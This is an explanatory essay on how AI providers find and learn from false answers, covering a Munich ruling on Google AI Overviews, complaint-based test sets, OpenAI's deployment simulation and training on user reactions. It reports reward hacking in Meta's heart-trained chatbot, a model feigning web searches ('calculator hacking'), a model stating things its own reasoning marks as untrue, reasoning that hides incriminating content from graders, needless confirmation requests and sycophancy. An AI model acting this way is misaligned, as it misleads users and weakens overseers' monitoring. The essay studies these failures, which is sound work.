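Most people harmed by a false answer cannot provoke widespread ridicule of it, and two related publishing companies in Munich had to use lawyers instead. In January 2026, AI Overviews linked them to scams and "subscription traps", apparently because the system had confused them with other companies. Their complaint progressed slowly, as the judgment shows (LG München I, 2026). On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter, also by email, demanding that it stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced a very similar text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

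In the 2020 election case, by contrast, Google corrected the answer in less than a day. This may be partly because anyone can look up a president, while checking a small publisher's business practices takes work. Google argued in court that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation of the law. But the publishers' case also involved no public embarrassment, which probably made it less urgent.

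On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction, which the press reported in June. It prohibits Google from repeating a list of claims about the two publishers in AI Overviews like those in the case. The list includes claims that the publishers run scams, lure customers into subscriptions, keep demanding payment from people who have already paid, and often change their names to avoid identification. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000 or lead to up to six months' detention for its managers. The court rejected a small part of the publishers' application.

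Google had objected that the application did not specify the search terms. The court found this unnecessary because the publishers had identified the Overviews and the statements in them. It added that Google's autocomplete suggested the search to people who typed in the company's name, which nobody disputed. Blocking one query would therefore be a risky way to comply, since the same claims could return with a different search. Google also argued that the Overview had already changed. The newer text included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The court granted the injunction anyway.

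The court's reasoning could affect many more answers than these. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had treated search engines as indirectly responsible for what they link to, and liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because an Overview is Google's own content. According to PPC Land (2026), the court gave three grounds: Overviews have their own wording, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave victims without a legal remedy. The second ground conflicts with Google's assurance in 2024 that Overviews rarely contain made-up information.

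The court rejected Google's argument that it was not responsible because users could check the sources. It also refused to limit the injunction to Germany. The order does not require every Overview to be accurate, but if other courts adopt the same reasoning, a company defamed by an AI answer would not have to complain first and wait for the provider to react. Removing an answer after a user reports it would then be too late to prevent liability, however quickly the provider acted.

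Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal and suggests that the company could remove AI Overviews in Germany if it loses. That would be the broadest block, since it would remove accurate answers too. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address the question first in another case, because a court in Hamm reached a similar conclusion under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal.

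## Turning complaints into test sets

A lawyer's letter or a viral screenshot identifies one disputed answer, but most of the reactions a provider collects are vaguer and too numerous for its employees to read. The provider has to reduce millions of ratings, corrections and retries to a short list of confirmed failures. It can then save the prompts that led to those failures and test every new model on them before release.

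### From reactions to confirmed failures

The first step is to remove identifying details, since complaints can contain names, illnesses or travel plans. OpenAI automatically deletes account identifiers and other identifying details from ChatGPT conversations before it tests models on them. But deleting too much can make an answer impossible to check. If the software removes the name of a small harbour because it mistakes it for part of the traveller's address, reviewers can't check the ferry time.

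The provider then groups similar complaints. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, the tool used in the Stanford study of friction, to do this privately. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers, which are similar for summaries with similar meanings, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. A language model then names the groups and arranges them under broader headings. Clio drops very small groups because they could reveal what a particular person had asked. A fault reported by only one user would therefore disappear, so the provider needs another way to find rare and serious complaints.

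Someone also has to decide how to group the complaints. Grouping by topic would put the false ferry time with complaints about luggage and seasickness. It is more useful to an engineer to group by what the user said was wrong, which would put the ferry time with invented opening hours for clinics and museums, because a single repair might fix them all.

A large group of complaints may contain few actual model errors, so reviewers randomly sample each group and check the sample against independent sources. In this invented example, they check 100 reports per group and give each type of failure a harm score.

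| Complaint | Reports | Confirmed out of 100 | Estimated bad answers | Harm score | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine dose | 300 | 40 | 120 | 100 | 12,000 |
| Invented departure time | 4,000 | 60 | 2,400 | 3 | 7,200 |
| Stiff or unfriendly answer | 20,000 | 2 | 400 | 1 | 400 |

Sampling each group separately ensures that the small groups are well represented. A random sample of 300 from all 24,300 reports would include only about four on medicine doses. The ranking depends heavily on the harm scores, though. If the reviewers gave a wrong dose a score of 50 instead of 100, invented departure times would come first. The ranking also reflects who complains, because nobody has counted the wrong doses that patients believed.

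OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a 0-to-4 harm scale of this kind for coding agents. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader plan by the model to act against its users' or developers' wishes. A scale for false answers would have to work differently, because their harm depends mostly on what people do with them.

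### How OpenAI scores a user-flagged set

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that model's August update, describes three sets of difficult prompts. The first comes from user-flagged ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, the second represents ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, and the third consists of hard medical, legal and financial questions. The new model answers all of them, and a grading model with web access checks the answers for factual errors.

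OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are false and the share of responses that contain at least one false claim, and the two can differ a lot. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. A model can therefore lower its response-level error rate just by writing shorter answers.

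For the user-flagged set, the GPT-5.6 system card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead report how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the specific error the user reported. In the ferry example, a new model might give the right time, 18:10, but name the wrong pier. It would not be repeating the reported error, but the traveller could still miss the ferry. A provider that counted only repeated errors would overlook the wrong pier. It might also overrate a model that had memorised the corrections to old complaints without learning to look up timetables.

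The share of answers with any error has the opposite weakness. It could fall because the model makes fewer small mistakes about ticket offices and piers, even if it still gives the false departure time that drew the complaint. The two measures can also improve by different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated reported errors significantly less often.

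Counting repeated errors works only if the user was right. If the traveller with last summer's timetable had flagged 18:10 as false, a new model that correctly answered 18:10 would appear to repeat an error. In its descriptions of the set, OpenAI does not explain how it checks the reports or say how many conversations the set contains.

A test set built from complaints can also favour new models. Suppose an older and a newer model each always fail the same 10% of questions, but the questions one fails are unrelated to those the other fails. If the provider builds the test from errors that users found in the older model, the older model will get every question wrong and the newer one only 10%. Real models share many weaknesses and vary their answers, so the effect should be much smaller in practice. But OpenAI's set comes from its earlier models, so some of a new model's apparent progress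 may only mean that it makes different mistakes. Testing both models on complaints about a third one would reduce this bias.

OpenAI warns that error rates on the user-flagged set should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the set contains questions that have already caused trouble. The set can also exaggerate how fast a model is improving. In the earlier hypothetical of a million chatbot answers, 10,000 errors that users could recognise led to 800 complaints, and 40,000 convincing errors led to only 200. If engineers fixed half of the recognisable errors and none of the convincing ones, errors on a set built from those complaints would fall by 40%, from 1,000 to 600. Errors in ordinary use would fall by only 10%, from 50,000 to 45,000.

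### Replaying ordinary conversations

A provider has to start from ordinary conversations to forecast how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's deployment simulation, a method published in June 2026, has a new model answer questions from past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour.

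Suppose a traveller asked ChatGPT about hotels on an island, then the last ferry, then restaurants. If the program randomly picks the ferry question, it keeps the conversation up to and including that question, and the candidate model, which OpenAI is considering for release, writes the next answer. An automated audit then searches many such answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and the researchers add any important ones to their categories.

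Next, the researchers finalize the instructions for a grading model in each category and count how many answers it flags. If it flags 20 out of 100,000, they forecast the same rate for the released model. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results. Changing the instructions in between would spoil the comparison, since a stricter grader would find more faults even if the model behaved as expected.

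The simulation stops after one answer, so it can't show how the traveller would have replied. In preliminary experiments, simulating several exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### How good the forecasts were

The best-known result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 92% of cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives this figure in its summary. It comes from 13 cases, all involving prohibited content such as hate or sexual material, in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a collection of hard prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, was right in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

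The median error was only a factor of 1.5, but individual forecasts could be much worse. The table shows five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
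| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Presenting as true what the model's own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in false statements about tools. But it also predicted that the rate of invented facts would be less than half of GPT-5.2's, and the actual rate rose.

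Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is encouraging because large changes matter most for a release decision. However, developers don't know before the release which rates will change, so they cannot use the simulation only where it works best.

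The researchers registered a first version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the forecasts.

To find out why some forecasts failed, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations users had already had with it. Since the model and the questions were the same, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

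Tools such as web search are hard to simulate because the outside world changes. A candidate model that looks up a January ferry question in June may find the summer timetable. For coding agents, OpenAI uses a language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge had to pick the real recording from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. A similar simulator could give the candidate model the ferry timetable as it was in January.

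OpenAI has since made the simulation a regular part of its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it simulated both the new model and GPT-5.5 and compared the results, so that a flaw affecting both equally would cancel out. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use, because the simulation method had changed too much.

### Errors that nobody reported

The behaviour in the last row of the table, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1 and shows why a provider should not rely on complaints alone. Users who asked for a calculation and got the right result had no reason to complain, and probably didn't know that the model had only appeared to search the web. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. However, calculator hacking was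 fairly common, and it was the only new type of misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period, so this one success is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer faults.

The sample size limits which faults a simulation can find. A known fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages, OpenAI's lower limit, has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000. Discovering a new type of fault requires more examples. After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and assumed that they would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could be confident of finding new types with a rate of about 0.003%, or one in 35,000, and they found none.

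Complaints are better than random samples for finding rare faults that users can recognise. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day, and one in a million tells people to eat rocks. A random sample of 200,000 answers would probably include none of these. But 1,000 people a day would see one, and if 2% of them complained, the provider would receive 20 reports a day.

Tests built from past failures are less reliable for judging whether a fault is becoming more common in ordinary use. OpenAI's set of hard prompts resembles a user-flagged set in this respect, although it covers prohibited content rather than factual errors. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the share of unsafe answers to hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such answers in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A simulation had correctly predicted a fall in real conversations.

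Sampling all traffic finds unnoticed errors only if the grader checks for them and can recognise them. None of the 20 categories covers ordinary factual mistakes. A false ferry time counts as an invented fact only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the time is untrue, so the grader would not flag a mistake that looks sincere. OpenAI notes that the simulation could measure any property of a model's answers. For example, OpenAI could run the web-connected grader from its factuality tests on a random sample of simulated answers to forecast the share of answers that contain an error.

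Graders that read the model's reasoning may also become less effective. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A drop in the measured rate of invented facts could then mean either that the model invents fewer or that its reasoning reveals fewer.

Even a random sample of the logs does not represent all users. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. Their simulation therefore could not have shown, for example, that a new model often misread uploaded timetables.

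Outside researchers have no access to these logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

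## Training models on user reactions

Engineers can test a new model on old failures, but they usually have to train it to make such failures less common. They can train it on answers that users marked as good or bad. They can also train a second model to predict users' reactions and use its predictions as a reward signal, or rewrite a failed answer and train on the new version. The table applies each method to a user's complaint that the last ferry leaves at 18:10, not 19:40.

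| Method | Training data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad labels | The question and the answer "19:40", marked as bad | "19:40" becomes less likely |
| Reward model | Many answers and users' reactions to them | Answers that users would probably like become more likely |
| Rewriting | The question and the new answer "18:10" | "18:10" becomes more likely |

### Good and bad labels

A thumbs-down rates a single answer, but the leading training methods of the early 2020s needed people to say which of two answers they preferred. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

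For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the method compares the answer's probability under the model in training with its probability under a frozen copy of the original:

*r* = log( *p*new(*y* | *x*) / *p*old(*y* | *x*) ).

If training has made the answer more likely, *r* is positive. The reference point *z* measures how far the new model has moved from the old one overall. Training tries to minimise the loss, which is

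- *w*good × [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))] for a good answer, and
- *w*bad × [1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))] for a bad one.

Here σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the two weights set how much each label counts. If training changes the model indiscriminately, *z* rises along with *r*, and the loss on good answers does not fall.

Suppose the old model outputs "19:40" with a probability of 20%, and a user marks this answer as bad. With both weights and β set to 1 and *z* at 0, the loss starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.33 if training halves the probability to 10%, and rises to 0.67 if training doubles it to 40%. The label doesn't include a better answer, so the model may output "18:10" or "19:20" more often instead.

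Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the good examples together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones together. In conversations with ten complaints for every compliment, each compliment would then count 10 to 15 times as much as a complaint. This can be dangerous because people also praise harmful answers. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined praise in the LMSYS collection of public chats and found that many of the users who praised the model did so to encourage it to break its safety rules. For tasks such as preventing toxic language, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the bad examples more total weight instead.

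The method is partly robust to wrong labels. If the rest of the training keeps making an answer labeled good much less likely, that answer's influence shrinks almost to zero. This helps when the user clicked the wrong button, but it may also stop the model from learning a correct answer that is hard to learn.

For models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat a leading method that trains on pairs of answers. One 7-billion-parameter model still did better with KTO than with the pair-based method after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. But the labels were cleaner than users' live reactions. They came from existing preference datasets, with the preferred answer in each pair counted as good and the other as bad.

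When Liu and colleagues applied KTO to praise and complaints from real chats, the results were mixed. They trained two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on chats from either LMSYS or WildChat. On WildBench, a test of difficult requests from real users, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS chats and to 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral's score rose from −19.0 to −18.8 with LMSYS and to 11.7 with WildChat. Both models did about as well as before or better on MT-Bench, which has 80 shorter questions written by people.

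### How Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts

A reward model can score answers that no user has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained one on a single type of reaction, the Love Reaction. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it this heart. Only about 0.1% of answers get one.

Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would come back. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their answers on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. People who like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, so this doesn't show that better answers brought people back.

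The researchers collected a million answers, 10% of them with a heart, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability *p* that an answer would get one. The loss was −log *p* for answers with a heart and −log(1 − *p*) for the others. An answer without a heart therefore counted as a negative example, although almost all good answers get none. The model can learn which answers attract more hearts, but a low score is poor evidence that an answer is bad.

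The scoring model was very good at predicting hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the average score of a version's answers to 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried that version.

Reinforcement learning with such a model aims to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the old model).

Meta's chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. The distance term discourages the chatbot from changing too much in pursuit of a high score. Two other reward models, trained on experts' judgements, scored helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3). The researchers kept those weights fixed and trained three versions of the chatbot, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million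 prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases are small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million answers to about 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person can write many of them.

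The extra "byes" are a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, so training made the chatbot say goodbye more often. With the highest weight, it sometimes did so in every reply, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, which could leave vague requests unresolved more often.

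The tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score of the version with that increase fell by 16%. They preferred the version with a weight of 0.1.

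The reward model's most important weakness for finding bad answers is that it appeared to be poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual ones. It might well score a warm message about a 19:40 ferry above a dry correction. It also tended to penalise justified refusals, and filtering the training data hardly helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety score to compensate. The researchers advise against judging a new model on hearts without also checking its helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They also suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, which might stop the needless goodbyes.

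### Rewriting the failed answer

A complaint often contains more information than a heart or a thumbs-down, and rewriting tries to use it. The developer gives a model the original question, the bad answer and the complaint, and asks for a better answer *y′*. A second model, or the same one, then trains on the question and *y′* without seeing the complaint. The simplest loss is

−log *p*new(*y′* | *x*),

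which falls as the better answer becomes more likely. If the training works, the next traveller gets the right ferry time without having to complain.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, use the bad answer as well. For each complaint, the current model writes a new answer, usually with the complaint and an instruction to improve in view. Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs, with the loss

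−log σ( β(*r*new answer − *r*bad answer) ),

where *r* has the same meaning as in KTO. The loss falls when the new answer gains probability relative to the one that drew the complaint. The improved model then writes new answers for the next round, and so on.

The researchers tested this on conversations from *WildFeedback*, using complaints a language model had identified. After two rounds of training with about 11,000 complaints, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. In a comparison with about 4,000 examples, a rival method that used answers users had praised as the good examples reduced the smaller model's score to 37.9. In a longer run of five rounds, DRIFT's score peaked in the fourth and dropped slightly in the fifth.

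DRIFT doesn't check whether its new answers are correct, so if the model replaces "19:40" with "19:15", training makes "19:15" more likely even if that is also wrong. The method assumes only that a new answer is usually better than one a user complained about. This is often reasonable in *WildFeedback*, where older ChatGPT models wrote the bad answers, but it could fail when a model keeps inventing the same kind of fact.

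DRIFT did nearly as well when Wang and colleagues hid the user's complaint and had the model answer the original question again. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which answers failed rather than why they failed.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* by Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) as another example of training on feedback that users give spontaneously in conversation. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from such feedback.

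### Are complaints too noisy?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. From each of the two collections, they took 20,000 conversations containing a complaint. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, write two replacements for each answer, one given only the question and the other also given the old answer and the complaint. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on each set of new answers. Each pair of numbers in this table gives the score without the complaints, then the score with them.

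| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Training on answers shaped by complaints improved results in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench. This may be because WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained this way may learn to guess at unstated wishes and follow clear instructions less closely.

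Complaints were a poor guide to which questions to train on. On WildBench, models trained on new answers to randomly chosen questions did better than models trained on new answers to questions that had led to complaints. The difference was slight in some comparisons and clear in others.

Some of the noise may have come from the detector rather than the users. In a test on whole conversations, the detector had a precision of 61% and a recall of 36% for feedback of any kind, so many of the supposed complaints may have been ordinary messages.

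Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that the feedback is useful and the usual evaluation is at fault. In their experiment on real conversations, models fixed more problems when given the user's complaint.

The researchers also created errors deliberately, so that they would know exactly what was wrong. They started with answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. A language model then wrote four flawed versions of each answer, each with a different type of error, such as a swapped name, a missing step, a reversed condition or a confusion of cause and effect. For each of the 2,000 resulting answers, the model also wrote a short complaint in the style of a user typing quickly.

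The large model, Gemini 3 Flash, corrected 86.3% of the errors when told only to improve the answer, and 95.6% when it also saw a complaint that explained the fix. For the small model, Qwen3-8B, the figures were 49.2% and 80.8%. In a smaller test, even a bare "Wrong" with no correction helped, raising the small model's success rate by about 10 percentage points and the large model's by about three.

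The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected revision 80.8% of the time for the small model but only 54.6% of the time for the large model. It did even worse on the real complaints.

When an original answer and its copy differed only by a planted error, the judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time for every type of error. Revisions differ in many other ways, though. Models that had seen the complaint made more changes to facts, logic and completeness, while those that hadn't focused more on tone and formatting, which the judge seems to have favoured.

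LLM judges also tend to be worse at recognizing corrections of errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time for errors Gemini could fix unaided, and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with the complaint. If this pattern is general, LLM judges most undervalue feedback on errors they can't fix without it, which is the feedback providers need most.

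The results on real complaints are weaker than those on planted errors. Another language model judged whether a revision had fixed a problem by checking whether it did what the complaint asked. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on the planted errors (kappa 0.81), but much less on 63 real exchanges (kappa 0.24). A complaint such as "That's wrong" doesn't give the checker enough information to identify the right answer. The check also favours revisions made with access to the complaint, even if the user was mistaken. For example, if a traveller with an old timetable insists on 19:40, a revision that adopts that time passes the check.

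Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. Both findings can be true, because they showed that a complaint can help a model repair the answer it was about, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether training on repaired answers improves replies to other questions. GPT-4 graded both tests and WildBench has the harder questions, so the judge's bias could have hidden some of the benefit in the earlier study. But a preference for tidy formatting is unlikely to explain all of Mistral's drop from 51.7 to 31.8. Retraining on both sets of answers and scoring the models on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test, would help settle the dispute.

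### Separating corrections from preferences

A single message can contain both useful and useless feedback. Suppose the traveller writes, "No, it's 18:10 on Sundays. Could you put the times in a table? And what's the weather on Monday?" The correction should apply to everyone who asks about the Sunday ferry, but only some of them would want a table, and the weather question has nothing to do with the bad answer.

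*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits messages this way before training. The model divides each message into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point is a *Fix* if every fully valid answer would have to satisfy it, and a *Spec* if only some valid answers would. The rest are *Null*, and the model learns nothing from them. Only a Fix justifies a change for everyone. In WildFB, a collection of real feedback, one of the paper's models classified 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

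The researchers trained two small add-ons to the same frozen model. The first, called the Generalist, is trained on the Fixes. At each word of the old answer, the frozen model is given the correction and computes how likely each possible word is. The Generalist learns to match these probabilities without seeing the correction, while a second term in the loss keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

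The second add-on, the Specialist, reads the Generalist's answer and either leaves it unchanged or proposes a change. It learned this from the Specs, so it might suggest a table for a long list of departures but not for a single departure time.

The Specialist had to learn when to leave an answer alone. After training on real feedback, the 14-billion-parameter model followed all the instructions in 69.7% of the prompts on IFEval, a test of instruction following, up from about 65.9%. Training the Specialist only on cases that needed a change lowered the score to 57.6%, well below that of the untrained model. The full version changed fewer than a fifth of the Generalist's answers on every test.

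The gains from real feedback were otherwise modest. On new requests from the same collection, the model's win rate against the original answers rose by about one percentage point, according to an automatic scorer, and its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Li and colleagues found that feedback was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 50.4% of tasks with real users and 97.0% of tasks with simulated users. Training methods that do well with simulated users may therefore do much worse after release.

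The labeling model doesn't look up whether a correction is true, so it could easily classify "No, it's 19:40" as a Fix even if that time is wrong.

### Learning overnight from polite users

Wrong lessons can accumulate if a model keeps training on its own work. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with models small enough to run on a phone. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Kongsilp varied the judge and repeated most experiments with five copies of the model.

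When the judge knew the true result of each purchase, the average score on a fixed test rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Letting them also read the user's reaction didn't prevent the decline. In a year-long run, models that judged themselves this way peaked at 52 in the first week and ended at 5.

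Kongsilp then built a separate judge that was never trained alongside the shopping model. It received only the request and the user's reaction, and could abstain if the reaction was unclear. An early version failed when the simulated users became more realistic, because some gave up politely. When one wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left without buying anything, the judge gave the attempt the top score. On the first night, three of the five models trained on one to three such failures each. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

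The next version first checked whether the reaction clearly showed that the result was good or bad, and abstained if it didn't. On recorded reactions in which users complained politely or gave up, it counted 1.0% as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. It also counted fewer plain statements of satisfaction as successes, 59% instead of 70%.

This caution helped for about two weeks. On day 14, four of the five models scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true results. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single polite failure on the first night. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true results. Too few lessons may have caused the decline, but some models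 in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting a model trained on true results to two lessons a day.

These results come from tiny models and simulated users. In the shop, the models learned almost nothing except to complete a purchase instead of searching until they ran out of steps, so a few examples could teach or ruin the skill. A large chatbot trained on many kinds of data would probably be less fragile. Kongsilp also designed the final judge after seeing the earlier one fail on the same simulated users, so it may look better than it would with new users.

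The last experiment used a customer-service test in which the customer can't see whether the agent has really changed a booking or an order. The judge correctly recognised the customers' thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. The share also fell, from 23% to 13%, for models trained only on real successes, so misplaced thanks don't explain the whole drop. Most of these models' training examples came from airline tasks, and they got worse at the others. With three copies of each model, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

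Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and using later actions, such as a return or a cancelled booking, as further evidence.

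## What happens when a model is optimised for approval or engagement

Kongsilp's small models got worse partly because they learned from users who were polite about failures. But sincere ratings can also make a model less accurate, because people may prefer the less accurate of two answers. When accuracy and approval conflict, the outcome depends on how much weight training gives each.

Suppose a developer scores every answer with

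total reward = accuracy reward + *w* × user reward,

where *w* is the weight on users' approval. A user asks a chatbot whether her plan for a café will work. An honest answer explains that the rent will probably exceed the profits, and scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. A flattering answer praises the plan and mentions the rent in passing, and scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight *w* | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
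|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.28 |

The flattering answer scores higher when *w* exceeds 0.5, which is the honest answer's lead in accuracy (0.2) divided by the flattering answer's lead in approval (0.4).

Training can start to favour flattering answers even if nobody increases the weight on approval. For example, an honest answer might score 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering answer 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.4, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.00 to 0.96. If a change elsewhere in training reduces the weight on accuracy to 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.68.

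### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using it each week at the time. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

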